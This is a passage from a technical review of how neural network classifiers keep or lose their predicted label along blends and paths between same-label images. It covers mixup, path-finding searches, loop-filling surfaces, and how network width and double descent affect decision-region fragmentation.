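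It is less clear how well the MNIST figures carry over to colour photographs. *Neural Expansion* reports coverage above 80 per cent on standard data sets, but its detailed figures for photographs come from test images that the researchers had attacked with small adversarial perturbations. Among attacked images that the network still classified correctly, coverage was 84 to 87 per cent for the fully connected MNIST network and 64 to 69 per cent for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, it was only 16 to 20 per cent for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, an image network built on attention.

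The transformer's figure comes from at most 53 images per attack, and the network chose from 1,000 labels rather than ten. An attack may also leave an image close to a decision boundary without changing its label. The low figure shows that a network can often fail to keep the label along the whole line even when it classifies both ends correctly, but for these reasons it is not an estimate for ordinary photographs.

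Conversely, an unbroken line can lead to a wrong prediction. The researchers trained networks on versions of MNIST in which some digits were up to 79 times as common as others. The networks often mistook rare digits for common ones, yet coverage stayed between 86.6 and 94.3 per cent. Coverage was much lower for inputs unlike anything in training. It was about 10 per cent when the researchers gave an MNIST network CIFAR-10 photographs that they had shrunk and turned grey.

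### Mixing in hidden layers

Tětková and colleagues calculated their retention score for blends of hidden-layer outputs, one layer at a time. This tests whether the decision regions are convex in each layer's output space.

The last hidden layer always scores 100 per cent, however accurate the classifier is. For example, data2vec, a 12-layer transformer pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images, was 46.8 per cent accurate with only a linear output layer trained on top, and 83.6 per cent accurate after all its layers were fine-tuned on labelled images. Both versions score 100 per cent at the last hidden layer, so only the scores at earlier layers can indicate what the network has learned.

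In those layers, Tětková and colleagues found substantial but incomplete convexity. In a network that recognises human activities from wrist-sensor data, the convexity score rose from about 80 per cent at the first measured layer to 100 per cent at the last. In a language model, most of the rise came in the second half of the network. Scores for ImageNet images were lower than for the other kinds of data, which the researchers attributed partly to the 1,000 classes.

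Fine-tuning generally raised the scores, including at the first measured layer of the activity network. Learning the labels therefore seems to make regions more convex even in layers well before the output, where convexity is not mathematically required.

However, a rising score doesn't show that each layer itself contributes, because a blend made at a later layer passes through fewer nonlinear steps that could change its label. Comparing two networks at the same depth avoids this problem.

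### What mixup training changes

Mixup might be expected to improve label retention because it trains a network on the kind of input that a mixing test uses. When two images share a class, mixup trains the network to keep the full label, since blending 70 per cent "cat" with 30 per cent "cat" gives a target of 100 per cent "cat".

Same-class pairs are rare, however. In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) paired training images at random. With balanced classes, both images belong to the same class 10 per cent of the time if there are 10 classes, and 0.1 per cent of the time if there are 1,000. Their CIFAR-10 networks went through 50,000 images 200 times, producing about 10 million blends, including about 100,000 same-class blends for each class. Ninety passes through ImageNet's 1.3 million images produce about 117 million blends, but only about 117 same-class blends for each class.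 On ImageNet they also used small values of α, so most blends were close to one of the originals.

Any effect on same-class lines in ImageNet must therefore come mostly from blends of different classes. Such an indirect effect is plausible because the target for a blend of a cat and a truck gives no weight to "dog", so the network learns to avoid predicting unrelated labels between images. The targets also change linearly along each line. If the network's probabilities changed linearly on every line too, all blends of two inputs with the same predicted label would keep that label, for the same reason as in a linear classifier.

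Zhang and colleagues blended random pairs of CIFAR-10 training images and counted a "miss" whenever the predicted label belonged to neither image. The network trained with mixup had fewer misses than one with standard training, and its output was less sensitive to small changes in the blended images. When both images belong to the same class, a miss means that the network did not predict that class for the blend. But about nine tenths of random CIFAR-10 pairs combine different classes, so the average miss rate mostly reflects those pairs.

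They also tried mixing only within classes, which directly trains the classifier to keep the shared label. Test error was 5.23 per cent, compared with 5.53 per cent for standard training and 4.24 per cent for mixup. With a stronger penalty on large weights, within-class mixing did slightly worse than standard training (5.55 against 5.18 per cent). Most of mixup's benefit for accuracy therefore comes from mixing different classes. The experiment did not measure how often the classifiers kept the label, which within-class mixing might improve even if accuracy hardly changes.

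Mixup may also help by preventing the memorisation of wrong labels, which is a likely cause of blends losing their label. When half of the CIFAR-10 training labels were random, standard training fitted almost all of the random labels (0.64 per cent error), while strong mixup left most of them unfitted (85.71 per cent error).

### Does mixup make the output linear?

*Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate machine learning ideas, suggests testing mixup's central claim by measuring whether the logits of modern networks vary roughly linearly with the mixing weight, as they should if mixup works as intended. This is not quite what the training targets require, since they are linear in the probabilities. With two labels, if one label's logit lead falls steadily from 4 to 2 to 0, its probability falls unevenly, from 98 to 88 to 50 per cent. For a pair of inputs with the same predicted label,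 either kind of linearity would guarantee that their mixtures keep that label.

Even perfect mixup training would not make the output linear between distant images. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) proves that, for one-dimensional inputs, the function that minimises the mixup loss is linear between neighbouring training points. Its slope can change at each point because blends of different pairs can produce the same input with different targets, and the best output is a compromise between those targets.

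The three training examples used earlier show the effect: −2 with label A, 0 with label B, and 3 with label A. The input −0.5 is a blend of −2 and 0 with a target of 25 per cent A, but it is also a blend of −2 and 3 with a target of 100 per cent A. If the mixing weight is uniform, blends of the first pair are 2.5 times as dense, because they cover a line of length 2 instead of 5. The best output is therefore

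(2.5 × 0.25 + 1 × 1)/3.5 ≈ 0.46

and the prediction is B. The same calculation at other points gives B everywhere between −0.6 and 0.6. Ideal mixup training would thus keep label A on 76 per cent of the line from −2 to 3, compared with 60 per cent for the two-neuron classifier. It would shrink the region of B without removing it, which is right here because 0 really does have label B.

For more general models, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, showed that the mixup loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus penalties on the output's slope and curvature at the training images. One penalty grows with the square of

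∇f(x) · (r − x)

where f is here the network's output, not its predicted label. This is the rate at which the output changes as x starts to move towards another training image r. Mixup therefore discourages rapid change in precisely the directions that a mixing test follows. The approximation matched the true loss closely for two small models on an artificial data set. It is built around the training images, though, so it describes the start of a line better than the middle.

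Measurements in deeper networks are mixed. *When does mixup promote local linearity in learned representations?* (Chaudhry, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2022) compared each layer's output for a blend of two test images with the blend of its outputs for the originals. All outputs were scaled to the same length to make layers comparable. In Wide ResNets trained on small labelled sets, mixup made the first layer and the logits more linear than standard training did, but several layers in between less linear. The logits matter most for retention because they determine the label. Nonlinear changes in the middle layers do no harm if later layers compensate for them.

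Chaudhry and colleagues also tried a version that needs no labels. It trains the network so that its output for a blend of images matches the same blend of its outputs for the individual images. This made every layer more linear than standard training did, and mixing more images at a time strengthened the effect. The objective also suits a mixing test better than ordinary mixup does, because it uses the network's own predictions instead of the true labels.

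The most recent evidence comes from distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, gave both networks blended images during the student's training, although the teacher had not trained on blends. They measured nonlinearity as

KL((1 − λ)p(x₁) + λp(x₂) ‖ p(z(λ)))

where p is the network's vector of probabilities and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The score is zero if the probabilities change linearly. The students became more linear between images than their teachers, even though on CIFAR they learned only from the teachers' outputs and never saw the true labels.

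That supports the idea that training on blends makes a network more linear, but the students were also much smaller than most of the teachers, which could explain part of the difference. The score is also a poor guide to label retention when it is averaged over random pairs. Suppose a network gives two cat images a 99 per cent probability of "cat" each, but gives their blend only 60 per cent, with the rest on one other label. The blend keeps the label, and the score is 0.46. If an equal blend of a cat and a truck instead gets 99 per cent "cat", the score is about 1.61, although the two images had no label in common. On CIFAR-100, about 99 per cent of random pairs have different labels. A tester could measure the effect of mixup on same-label pairs by training two otherwise identical networks, one with mixup and one without, and comparing their label retention on the same pairs.

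## Connecting same-label images when the straight line fails

If the straight line between two photographs of cats passes through images the network labels "dog", the "cat" region is not convex, but it may still be in one piece. In the diamond example from the first section, the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 0) leaves the region of label A, but a path around the diamond stays in that region.

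Li, Xu and colleagues point out in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) that two inputs can be connected in the full input space but not within a slice of it. A line is the narrowest slice, so a path along it cannot go around a region with a different label. If the predictions along the line run "cat, dog, cat", the line has three regions, but both "cat" stretches may belong to a single region of the full input space.

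A tester can show that a pair is connected by finding one path that works, but has to rule out every path to show that it is not connected.

### The path-finding algorithm

In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), a fuller version of their 2017 study, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start with a straight line between two images and bend it only where necessary to keep the predicted label the same.

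1. Classify closely spaced blends along the line between the two inputs. If they all keep the shared label, stop.
2. Otherwise, take the midpoint. If it has a different label, find the smallest change that gives it the shared label, and move it there.
3. Treat the two halves as new lines and repeat the procedure on each.

The result is a chain of straight segments that meet at *anchor points*. Step 2 applies a targeted adversarial perturbation to a blended image, so the corrected midpoint may not look any more like a cat than it did before.

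Suppose label B covers a disc of radius 1 around the origin of a plane, and label A covers the rest. The inputs (−2, 0.6) and (2, 0.6) both receive A, but their midpoint, (0, 0.6), receives B. The nearest part of A's region is just beyond (0, 1). If the search moves the midpoint slightly further, to (0, 1.1), both halves of the new path stay outside the disc and the search ends. The path is 4.12 long, compared with 4 for the straight line.

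In the two-neuron classifier, label A covers the inputs below −1 and those above 1, so no path within the label connects the two sides. Starting from −2 and 3, the search moves the midpoint, 0.5, to just above 1. It then moves the midpoint of the left half, about −0.5, to just below −1. Every later midpoint between these two anchor points lands near 0, and the search has to move it back to one side or the other, so the gap never closes. The published algorithm has no stopping rule and would run forever. A tester therefore has to limit the number of rounds, but a search that reaches the limit may have failed only because it needed more rounds or better corrections.

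### Three thousand pairs

Fawzi and colleagues ran the search on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds:

- two validation images with the same predicted label;
- a validation image and an image with a different predicted label, which they perturbed until it received the same one;
- a validation image and random noise, perturbed in the same way.

Every pair tested could be connected by a path along which the predicted label stayed the same. For all three kinds of pair, the paths had ten anchor points on average and were about 0.01 per cent longer than the straight line. GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 gave similar results. The region for a class therefore includes paths to inputs that look nothing like that class. The small detours are consistent with the earlier finding that about 80 per cent of two-image blends need no correction.

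These paths may bend slightly more than their lengths suggest. If two inputs are 100 units apart, a path of length 100.01 can stray up to 0.7 units from the line between them, which is still a small deviation.

Fawzi and colleagues checked each path at steps of about a ten-thousandth of the distance between the endpoints. In the 2017 version of their paper, they wrote that a continuous path "always exists". In 2018 they wrote that the "evidence hints" at this, and added that their sampling gives no formal certificate, because the path could cross the boundary between two sampled points. For a ReLU network, a tester could find any such crossing by running the exact line method of Sotoudeh and Thakur on each segment.

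An exactly verified path proves only that its two endpoints lie in the same connected piece of the region with that label. Even when a search finds paths for all 1,000 pairs of one kind, it could still fail for up to about 0.3 per cent of such pairs. The label might also occupy isolated pockets that contain none of the tested images.

### Paths by other methods

In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary connected unaltered pictures of ships. When the straight line between two pictures left the region the network labels "ship", they linked the two through other ship pictures, using only straight lines that stayed inside the region. Such chains joined every pair of ships they compared, and the same was true in the training set. They concluded that the region is star-shaped, meaning that some point in it can be joined to every other by a straight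 line that stays inside. The chains show only that these ships lie in one connected part of the region, which doesn't require the region to be star-shaped.

Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, used a method from chemistry called the nudged elastic band. It places a row of points along the straight line and moves them towards lower loss, while artificial springs keep them spread out. The table shows their results for 25 pairs of images from the same true class, in a ResNet50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

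| Where they drew the path | Straight line works | Only a curved path works | No path found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| First intermediate layer | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| Last layer | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The result in the last row is guaranteed whenever the network classifies both images correctly, because each label's region is convex in the last hidden layer's output space. With only 25 pairs, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 11 per cent. The study mainly adds a second search method, which reaches the same result on another network.

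### Paths with high confidence throughout

The predicted label can stay the same along a path even where the network is barely confident in it. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2025) looked for paths that meet a stricter condition, with the cross-entropy loss for the class below 0.001 at every point. This loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the class, so p stays above 99.9 per cent along the whole path. They call an input with very low loss a *mode*, a term from research on paths between the weights of trained networks.

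Their search differs from that of Fawzi and colleagues in which point it moves and how:

1. Compute the loss at 1,000 blends of images A and C, and find the blend B where it is highest.
2. Lower the loss at B by gradient descent, moving only at right angles to the line, so that B cannot slide towards an endpoint. Penalties discourage large changes and sharp pixel-to-pixel patterns.
3. Replace the line with two segments that meet at the adjusted point, and repeat on any segment where the loss is still too high.

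One round of adjustment was enough to connect the pairs of real photographs that Vrabel and colleagues show for GoogLeNet. In one example, the largest pixel change was between 1 and 5 per cent of the image's largest pixel value, and people could hardly tell the adjusted blend from the original. They found similar results for a vision transformer, a ResNet18 and two smaller networks. Transformers trained with heavier regularisation were harder to test because their loss on validation images never fell below about 0.05. Connecting images for these transformers typically took three or more segments.

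### Real and adversarial endpoints

Vrabel and colleagues also compared straight lines between two real images of the same class with straight lines from a real image to an adversarial one. They made each adversarial image by perturbing a photograph from another class until GoogLeNet put it in the real image's class. The table gives medians for 5,000 pairs of each kind, with probabilities calculated from the losses.

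| Measure | Real to real | Real to adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loss on the line | 1.79 | 5.99 |
| Probability of the class at that point | 17% | 0.25% |
| Rise in loss above the worse endpoint | 0.47 | 5.30 |

With a rise of 0.47, the probability falls to 63 per cent of its value at the less confident endpoint, and with a rise of 5.30 it falls to 0.5 per cent of that value. These figures alone don't determine whether the predicted label stays the same. A probability of 17 per cent may still be the highest among 1,000 labels, but at 0.25 per cent the label has almost certainly changed.

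Adversarial endpoints also needed more complicated detours. After one round of the search, the two new segments still had substantial peaks in the loss, so Vrabel and colleagues had to repeat the search on each. They suggest that adversarial images lie closer to the edge of the low-loss region because they come from another class. Fawzi and colleagues saw no such difference in their paths, perhaps because they required only that the label stay the same along the path, not that confidence stay high.

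The difference is large enough to help detect some attacks. Vrabel and colleagues used the loss along the line to a reference image, together with the logits, to identify Carlini–Wagner attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with 93.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.8 per cent for the best existing method in their comparison. For a simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method, their accuracy was 69.8 per cent, compared with 99.6 per cent for the best alternative. They did not test attackers who know about the detector.

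Whether the straight line keeps the same label depends heavily on how the misleading endpoint is made. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that starts from a picture of a goose and moves it step by step towards a picture of a terrier. At each step, the search removes the part of the movement that would most quickly change the network's confidence in "goose", then adds a small correction to restore any confidence lost. The final image looked like a terrier to people, but a ResNet-50 still classified it as a goose with very high confidence. Confidence also stayed very high along the straight line back to the original goose, although the search itself could follow a bent path. It dropped rapidly even slightly beyond the final image.

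A constant predicted label along a straight line is therefore no evidence that the images at both ends show the same kind of object. In a similar example with handwritten digits, Nguyen and colleagues connected two different-looking 5s through an adversarially altered 4, using two straight segments. Their network predicted "5" with high confidence at every sampled point.

### Does connectedness come for free?

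Nguyen and colleagues proved that every decision region of a network is connected if no hidden layer is wider than the input or the layer before it, the weight matrices have full rank, and the activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small positive number instead of setting them to zero, is one such activation function.

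Ordinary ReLU does not meet the condition on the activation function. Nguyen and colleagues built a ReLU network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each, in which the inputs assigned one label form two separate regions. When the first input is 0, the network assigns that label if the second input is below 1 or above 4. Practical image networks usually also break the width condition. For example, the first layer of a small convolutional network with 64 channels has 65,536 outputs for a CIFAR image, which has only 3,072 inputs. The paths found in such networks are therefore empirical results that no theorem guaranteed.

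Vrabel and colleagues conjecture a more general reason, which would apply even before training. Suppose the input space is divided into cubes so small that the network's output hardly changes within any of them. Two inputs are connected if a chain of neighbouring cubes with nearly the same output joins them. *Percolation theory* studies when such chains exist in a grid of random values. In a plane, each cell shares an edge with four others. If one cell in ten has a given value, a cell has only 0.4 matching neighbours on average, and chains soon end. In 3,072 dimensions, each cube shares a face with 6,144 others, of which about 614 match at the same rate, so a chain can almost always continue. They conjecture that in a randomly initialised network, the probability of failing to connect two inputs with similar outputs shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows.

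The argument's weakness is that it assumes the cubes receive their values independently, whereas neighbouring inputs in a real network have strongly correlated outputs. Vrabel and colleagues expect this to help, since positive correlation puts similar outputs next to each other, but they have not proved it and so present the statement as a conjecture. Their direct evidence is also limited. In an untrained ResNet18, they created two artificial inputs with low loss for the same class and connected them with four segments after two rounds of their search. Their procedure for creating such inputs did not converge on an untrained GoogLeNet.

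Training seems to make the paths simpler at first. For artificial inputs to the ResNet18, the average peak in loss along the straight line fell early in training, then levelled off while the results became more variable.

### Filling a loop with a surface

Suppose two paths connect the same pair of images, and every input on both paths is labeled "cat". Together, the paths form a loop. If a surface of "cat" inputs fills the loop, we can gradually deform one path into the other without leaving the "cat" region. This is impossible if the loop surrounds a hole in that region. In the diamond example, every point on a loop around the diamond has label A, but any surface that fills the loop in the plane must include points with label B.

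Extra dimensions remove some obstacles of this kind but not all. In three dimensions, a rubber band can slip off a ball but not off an infinitely long rod. A region can therefore be connected and still contain loops that no surface within the region fills, however many dimensions the input space has. A connected region without such loops is *simply connected*.

Swaminathan and Akgün tested whether same-label surfaces can fill loops in trained classifiers. They took four images with the same predicted label, joined them in a ring using Fawzi and colleagues' path search, and kept those four paths fixed. They then tried to fill the ring:

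1. Begin with a single four-cornered patch made of blends of the four images. With u and v each running from 0 to 1, the weights are (1 − u)(1 − v), u(1 − v), (1 − u)v and uv. The centre of the patch is 25 per cent of each image.
2. Classify a grid of points on the patch. If all have the shared label, accept the patch.
3. Otherwise, split the patch into four. If a new corner inside the ring has the wrong label, move it back with a small targeted perturbation.
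4. Repeat on the smaller patches, for up to 14 levels. Once a patch is small enough, accept it if its four corners have the right label, without checking its interior.

"Small enough" means no two corners differ by more than half a grey level. One grey level is the change from brightness 100 to 101 in every pixel and colour channel. The exact measure adjusts for each network's input scaling. If any patch reaches the last level without meeting either test, the whole construction counts as *unresolved*.

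Swaminathan and Akgün built one ring for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels in each of six classifiers. All 6,000 rings were accepted, and none went beyond level 10.

| Classifier | First patch sufficed | Mean number of final patches |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ResNet-50 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| ViT-B/16 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 38.6% | 5,198 |
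| Swin-T | 41.5% | 4,462 |

The middle column is in effect a mixing test with four images, since the first patch contains only their blends. In most cases some blend lost the label, but small corrections were always enough to complete the surface. The three newest designs needed the fewest corrections, but each classifier had its own set of images, so this is not a controlled comparison. The result also depends on the order of the images in the ring. When Swaminathan and Akgün rearranged the same four images, whether the first patch sufficed changed in about one class in five.

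### Trained and untrained networks

To see what training contributes, Swaminathan and Akgün repeated the test with small convolutional networks on CIFAR-100. An untrained network gives nearly every image the same label, so they first subtracted each logit's average over the test images. This spreads the predictions over more labels but also changes the classifier, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

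| Result | Trained | Untrained, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Loops accepted | 2,000 of 2,000 | 877 of 1,520 |
| First patch with the right label, typical share | 82% | 7% |

The untrained networks also needed about 7.5 times as many patches and nearly ten times as many corrections. The researchers drew ten loops from six images per class, so many of the loops share images, and the results are less certain than 2,000 independent trials would be.

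The other 643 loops in the untrained networks are unresolved. Before the filling began, the search had already connected the four images in each loop by paths on which every sampled point had the same label, so the unresolved loops are not evidence that the regions are disconnected. They also do not establish that the loops surround holes, because a surface that fills a loop may need more than 14 levels of splitting or lie further away than small corrections can reach.

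### What the surface test can detect

To check that their procedure didn't simply accept every loop, Swaminathan and Akgün also tried it on a loop that they knew could not be filled. They used a formula to define a region that is a flat ring in two coordinates and lets the other 3,070 take any value. The hole in the ring extends through all those other dimensions, like the rod in the earlier example, so no surface inside the region can fill a loop around it.

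With a hole of radius 12 grey levels, the procedure correctly failed. It ended with 73,249 patches, of which 14,732 had reached the last level without meeting either test. Some patches had to stretch across the hole however finely the procedure divided the surface. A loop that did not go around the hole passed with a single patch. The software reported success in both cases because it had produced a complete mesh, so users must check separately for patches that reached the last level.

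The procedure still correctly failed for smaller holes with radii of 4, 1 and 0.5 grey levels, but it wrongly accepted the loop for radii of 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. A patch of the permitted size can span a hole this small with all four corners on the correct side. The exact size limit applies only to this region and this loop, but trained classifiers could contain small holes that the test misses in the same way.

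Accepted surfaces can also leave the region. Swaminathan and Akgün rechecked two of their Swin-T surfaces on a finer grid and found the right label at 8,444 of 8,450 points. The other six were all on one surface, inside small patches whose interiors the procedure had not checked. That surface therefore does not fill its loop with a single label. A slightly different surface might, but the test does not show this.

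Stricter limits on patch size make such gaps smaller but require many more patches. Reducing the limit from 1 grey level to 0.125 multiplied the number of patches by about 36 in the 112 cases that succeeded at every setting. Some attempts also failed because the program could not correct a corner, including 3 of 121 at the strictest setting. Like the unresolved loops, these search failures do not establish whether a surface exists.

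## Smaller and larger networks compared

Larger networks seem less stable than smaller ones by some measures and more stable by others. As a ReLU network grows, two images become less likely to share an activation pattern, but its decision regions may become less fragmented. "Larger" can mean wider, with more neurons in each layer, or deeper, with more layers, and either change usually affects the network's accuracy and how long it needs to train.

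### Shared activation patterns

A pair of inputs with the same label and the same activation pattern is certain to pass a mixing test. Geng and colleagues easily found many such pairs in their 30-neuron networks, which had an accuracy of only about 30 per cent. They found only a few in larger networks with about 80 per cent accuracy, and none in still larger ones with more than 90 per cent. They attribute this to additional neurons cutting the input space into more pieces, which makes two images less likely to fall in the same piece.

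Size and accuracy rose together in these networks, so the search doesn't separate their effects. A simple calculation suggests that size alone could explain the result. Suppose each neuron has a 90 per cent chance of being in the same state for two images, independently of the other neurons. The chance that the images share a pattern, with every neuron in the same state, is then 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, for 30 neurons, and 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶, for 1,000. The MNIST test set contains about five million pairs of images of the same digit. Roughly 200,000 of these pairs would be expected to share a pattern in the 30-neuron network, but only about one would in a network with 146 neurons.

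Neurons in a real network are not independent. Many respond to the same features of an image, and each later layer depends on the layers before it. If 1,000 neurons formed 30 groups that always switched together, the chance of full agreement would again be 4 per cent. Some pairs of images are also much more alike than others. If one pair in a hundred were near-duplicates, and each neuron agreed on them with probability 0.999, about 0.4 per cent of all pairs would share a pattern even with 1,000 independent neurons. The calculation therefore shows how quickly shared patterns can disappear, but it doesn't predict how many pairs share a pattern in a real network.

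Hanin and Rolnick measured a related quantity, the number of linear regions that a line crosses. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST to test accuracies of 95 to 98 per cent and drew lines through the origin and a training image. Before training, the number of regions was close to the number of neurons. It fell slightly early in training, then rose again, but stayed near its starting value throughout. A line through a network with 1,000 neurons would therefore cross about 1,000 regions, though the stretch between two images contains only some of them. The typical distance from an input to the edge of its linear region shrank in proportion as the number of neurons grew, staying between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by that number.

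Huchette and colleagues note that this link between regions and neurons holds on average in randomly initialised networks of any depth. Hanin and Rolnick describe an exception, a deep network that computes a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth using only 3n + 4 neurons. With n = 10, 34 neurons produce 1,024 teeth. A classifier that compared this sawtooth with a constant at half its height would change its label about 2,000 times along the line. Adding modest random noise to the weights and biases removes most of this structure, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce it.

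### More pieces, same label

Losing the guarantee does not mean losing the label, because a neuron can switch without changing the prediction. For any numbers x and c,

ReLU(x − c) − ReLU(c − x) = x − c

The two neurons on the left switch at x = c, but together they compute a straight line. Suppose a classifier averages the outputs of 500 such pairs, with values of c spread between −2 and 3. The segment from −2 to 3 then has 500 breakpoints, and each of the 1,000 neurons changes state between its ends. The classifier is still exactly linear, so it passes every mixing test.

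Whether the predicted label stays the same along a line between two inputs depends on how much the logits bend at each breakpoint, and in which direction. If the bends are small or cancel out, the line can cross thousands of linear regions without leaving its decision region. The trained convolutional MNIST network described earlier predicted the same label all along about 96 per cent of lines, although probably few of the input pairs joined by those lines shared an activation pattern.

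*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) counted how many neurons switch on or off along a path through shifted copies of a test image. Across thousands of fully connected networks, the count depended so strongly on the number of neurons that it was not enough on its own to compare networks of different sizes. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites earlier work that reached a similar conclusion about the exact number of linear regions, and other work that found relatively simple regions near the data.

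### Label patches and double descent

By contrast, the number of single-label patches on a plane through three images can rise and then fall as a network grows, matching a pattern in test error called *double descent*.

Test error was traditionally expected to fall as a model grows, because the model can represent more of the real structure in the data, and then rise, because the model starts to memorise accidents of the training set. In double descent, the error then falls a second time. It peaks near the exact-fitting threshold, the model size at which training error first reaches about zero. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) brought double descent to wide attention, but according to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), the idea goes back about three decades further, and the effect also occurs in linear models and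 random forests.

A small linear model shows how extra parameters can help. Suppose two training examples have the features (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and their targets are 0 and 0.5. A model with two weights can fit both only if the weights are −5 and 5, so a change of 0.1 in the second feature moves the prediction by 0.5. If we add a third feature that is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second, infinitely many sets of weights fit both examples. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is about −0.025, 0.025 and 0.498. The same change in the second feature now moves the prediction by only 0.0025. The two-weight model is at the threshold, with just enough parameters to fit the data, so it has to use large weights. Parameters beyond the threshold allow a fit with smaller weights, which makes the prediction less sensitive to small changes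 in the input.

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, examined how network width affects decision regions. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data and varied the number of filters with a width parameter k, which is 64 in the standard network. One set of networks was trained on the original labels and another on data with 20 per cent of the labels replaced by wrong ones. Among the smaller networks, test error was lowest at k = 4. It rose to a peak at k = 10, near the interpolation threshold, and fell continuously as k increased further.

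With the wrong labels, planes through training images broke into many small patches when the network's width was near k = 10, while very narrow and very wide networks had smoother regions. The patches appeared even on a plane through three correctly labelled pictures of cars.

Mouton and colleagues measured this effect in networks with four convolutional layers of k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels, for values of k from 4 to 64. They trained the networks both with clean labels and with 10 per cent of the training images given a random different label, then counted patches on the 500 same-class planes described earlier. The average number of patches closely followed test error. It peaked near the exact-fitting threshold and then fell, and the peak was more pronounced with the wrong labels.

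Between k = 4 and k = 64, the number of convolutional neurons rises 16-fold and the number of weights between convolutional layers rises 256-fold. Shared activation patterns should become rarer throughout this range, whereas fragmentation falls over its upper part. Comparing a network well below the threshold with one near it would therefore suggest that larger networks are less stable, while comparing the one near the threshold with a much wider one would suggest that they are more stable.

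Some of the peak may come from wrong labels. If 10 per cent of images are mislabelled, about 27 per cent of random triplets contain at least one of them (1 − 0.9³), and a network that has memorised a wrong label may have an extra patch around that image. Wrong labels cannot explain the whole peak, since Somepalli and colleagues saw fragmentation between correctly labelled images. They don't explain the later fall either, because the widest networks also fit the wrong labels.

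Mouton and colleagues ruled out larger weights as the cause of fragmentation. They found similar trends on planes through hidden-layer outputs, with fewer patches at later layers. The number of patches followed validation error during training, so two networks may differ in fragmentation only because they were at different stages of training when tested.

The peak may not appear in every family of networks. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* warns that differences between training runs can hide it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent is not expected with early stopping, which means ending training before the network fits all the training data. Double descent is also generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. The evidence on fragmentation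 comes from CIFAR-10 networks, and the peaks are clearest in networks trained with deliberately wrong labels. The patch counts also include points outside the triangle of blends, so they are only indirect evidence about mixing.

### Smoothness along the line

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that wider networks learned rapidly varying functions more easily. This seems to conflict with their second experiment, in which the predictions of more accurate networks, including the wider ones in each family, varied less rapidly between images of the same class.

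One experiment added a wave to the training labels. As the overall size of an image's pixel values increased, the wave moved some of the label's probability from the correct class to the other classes and back again. Comparing the network's loss on held-out images with and without the wave in the labels showed how well it had learned the wave. With everything else fixed, wider networks learned a wave of frequency 0.039 more readily. One cycle of this wave covers about 26 units of distance, and lines between CIFAR-10 images are typically 50 to 100 units long.

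The other experiment used six networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels and measured the share of rapid variation along lines between held-out images. The more accurate networks had a smaller share on lines within a class and a larger share on lines between classes.

| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, width 32 | 89.4% |
| Wide ResNet, width 160 | 90.2% |
| Shake-Shake, width 32 | 92.2% |
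| Shake-Shake, width 96 | 93.5% |
| Shake-Shake, width 112 | 93.6% |
| PyramidNet | 95.8% |

(Shake-Shake networks and PyramidNet are other kinds of convolutional network with skip connections.)

The results are compatible because the training labels differ. A wide network can learn a rapid wave if the labels contain one, but correct labels are constant within a class, so the network can fit them without such variation. Memorising a wrong label requires a sudden change in the prediction. Extra width therefore seems likely to harm stability more when the training labels contain errors, at least until the network is large enough to fit them more smoothly.

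The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, because the wider networks in each family were also more accurate and the families differ in design. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also reduced rapid variation within classes without changing network size, by using more training images, better data augmentation (altered copies of the images) or self-distillation, in which a network learns from the outputs of an earlier one with the same design. Mild mixup, with α between 0.1 and 0.4, tended to widen the gap between the two kinds of line, but stronger mixup could increase rapid variation within classes. A small network might therefore be smoother than a large one that was trained less well.

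The pattern was also less consistent on ImageNet. During training, rapid variation in predictions within classes fell in some networks, such as the ResNets, and rose in others, such as CoAtNets, which combine convolutions with attention. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet classes are more varied. In most of the ten networks they tested, the classes with the most varied images also had the most rapid variation in predictions along the lines between their images.

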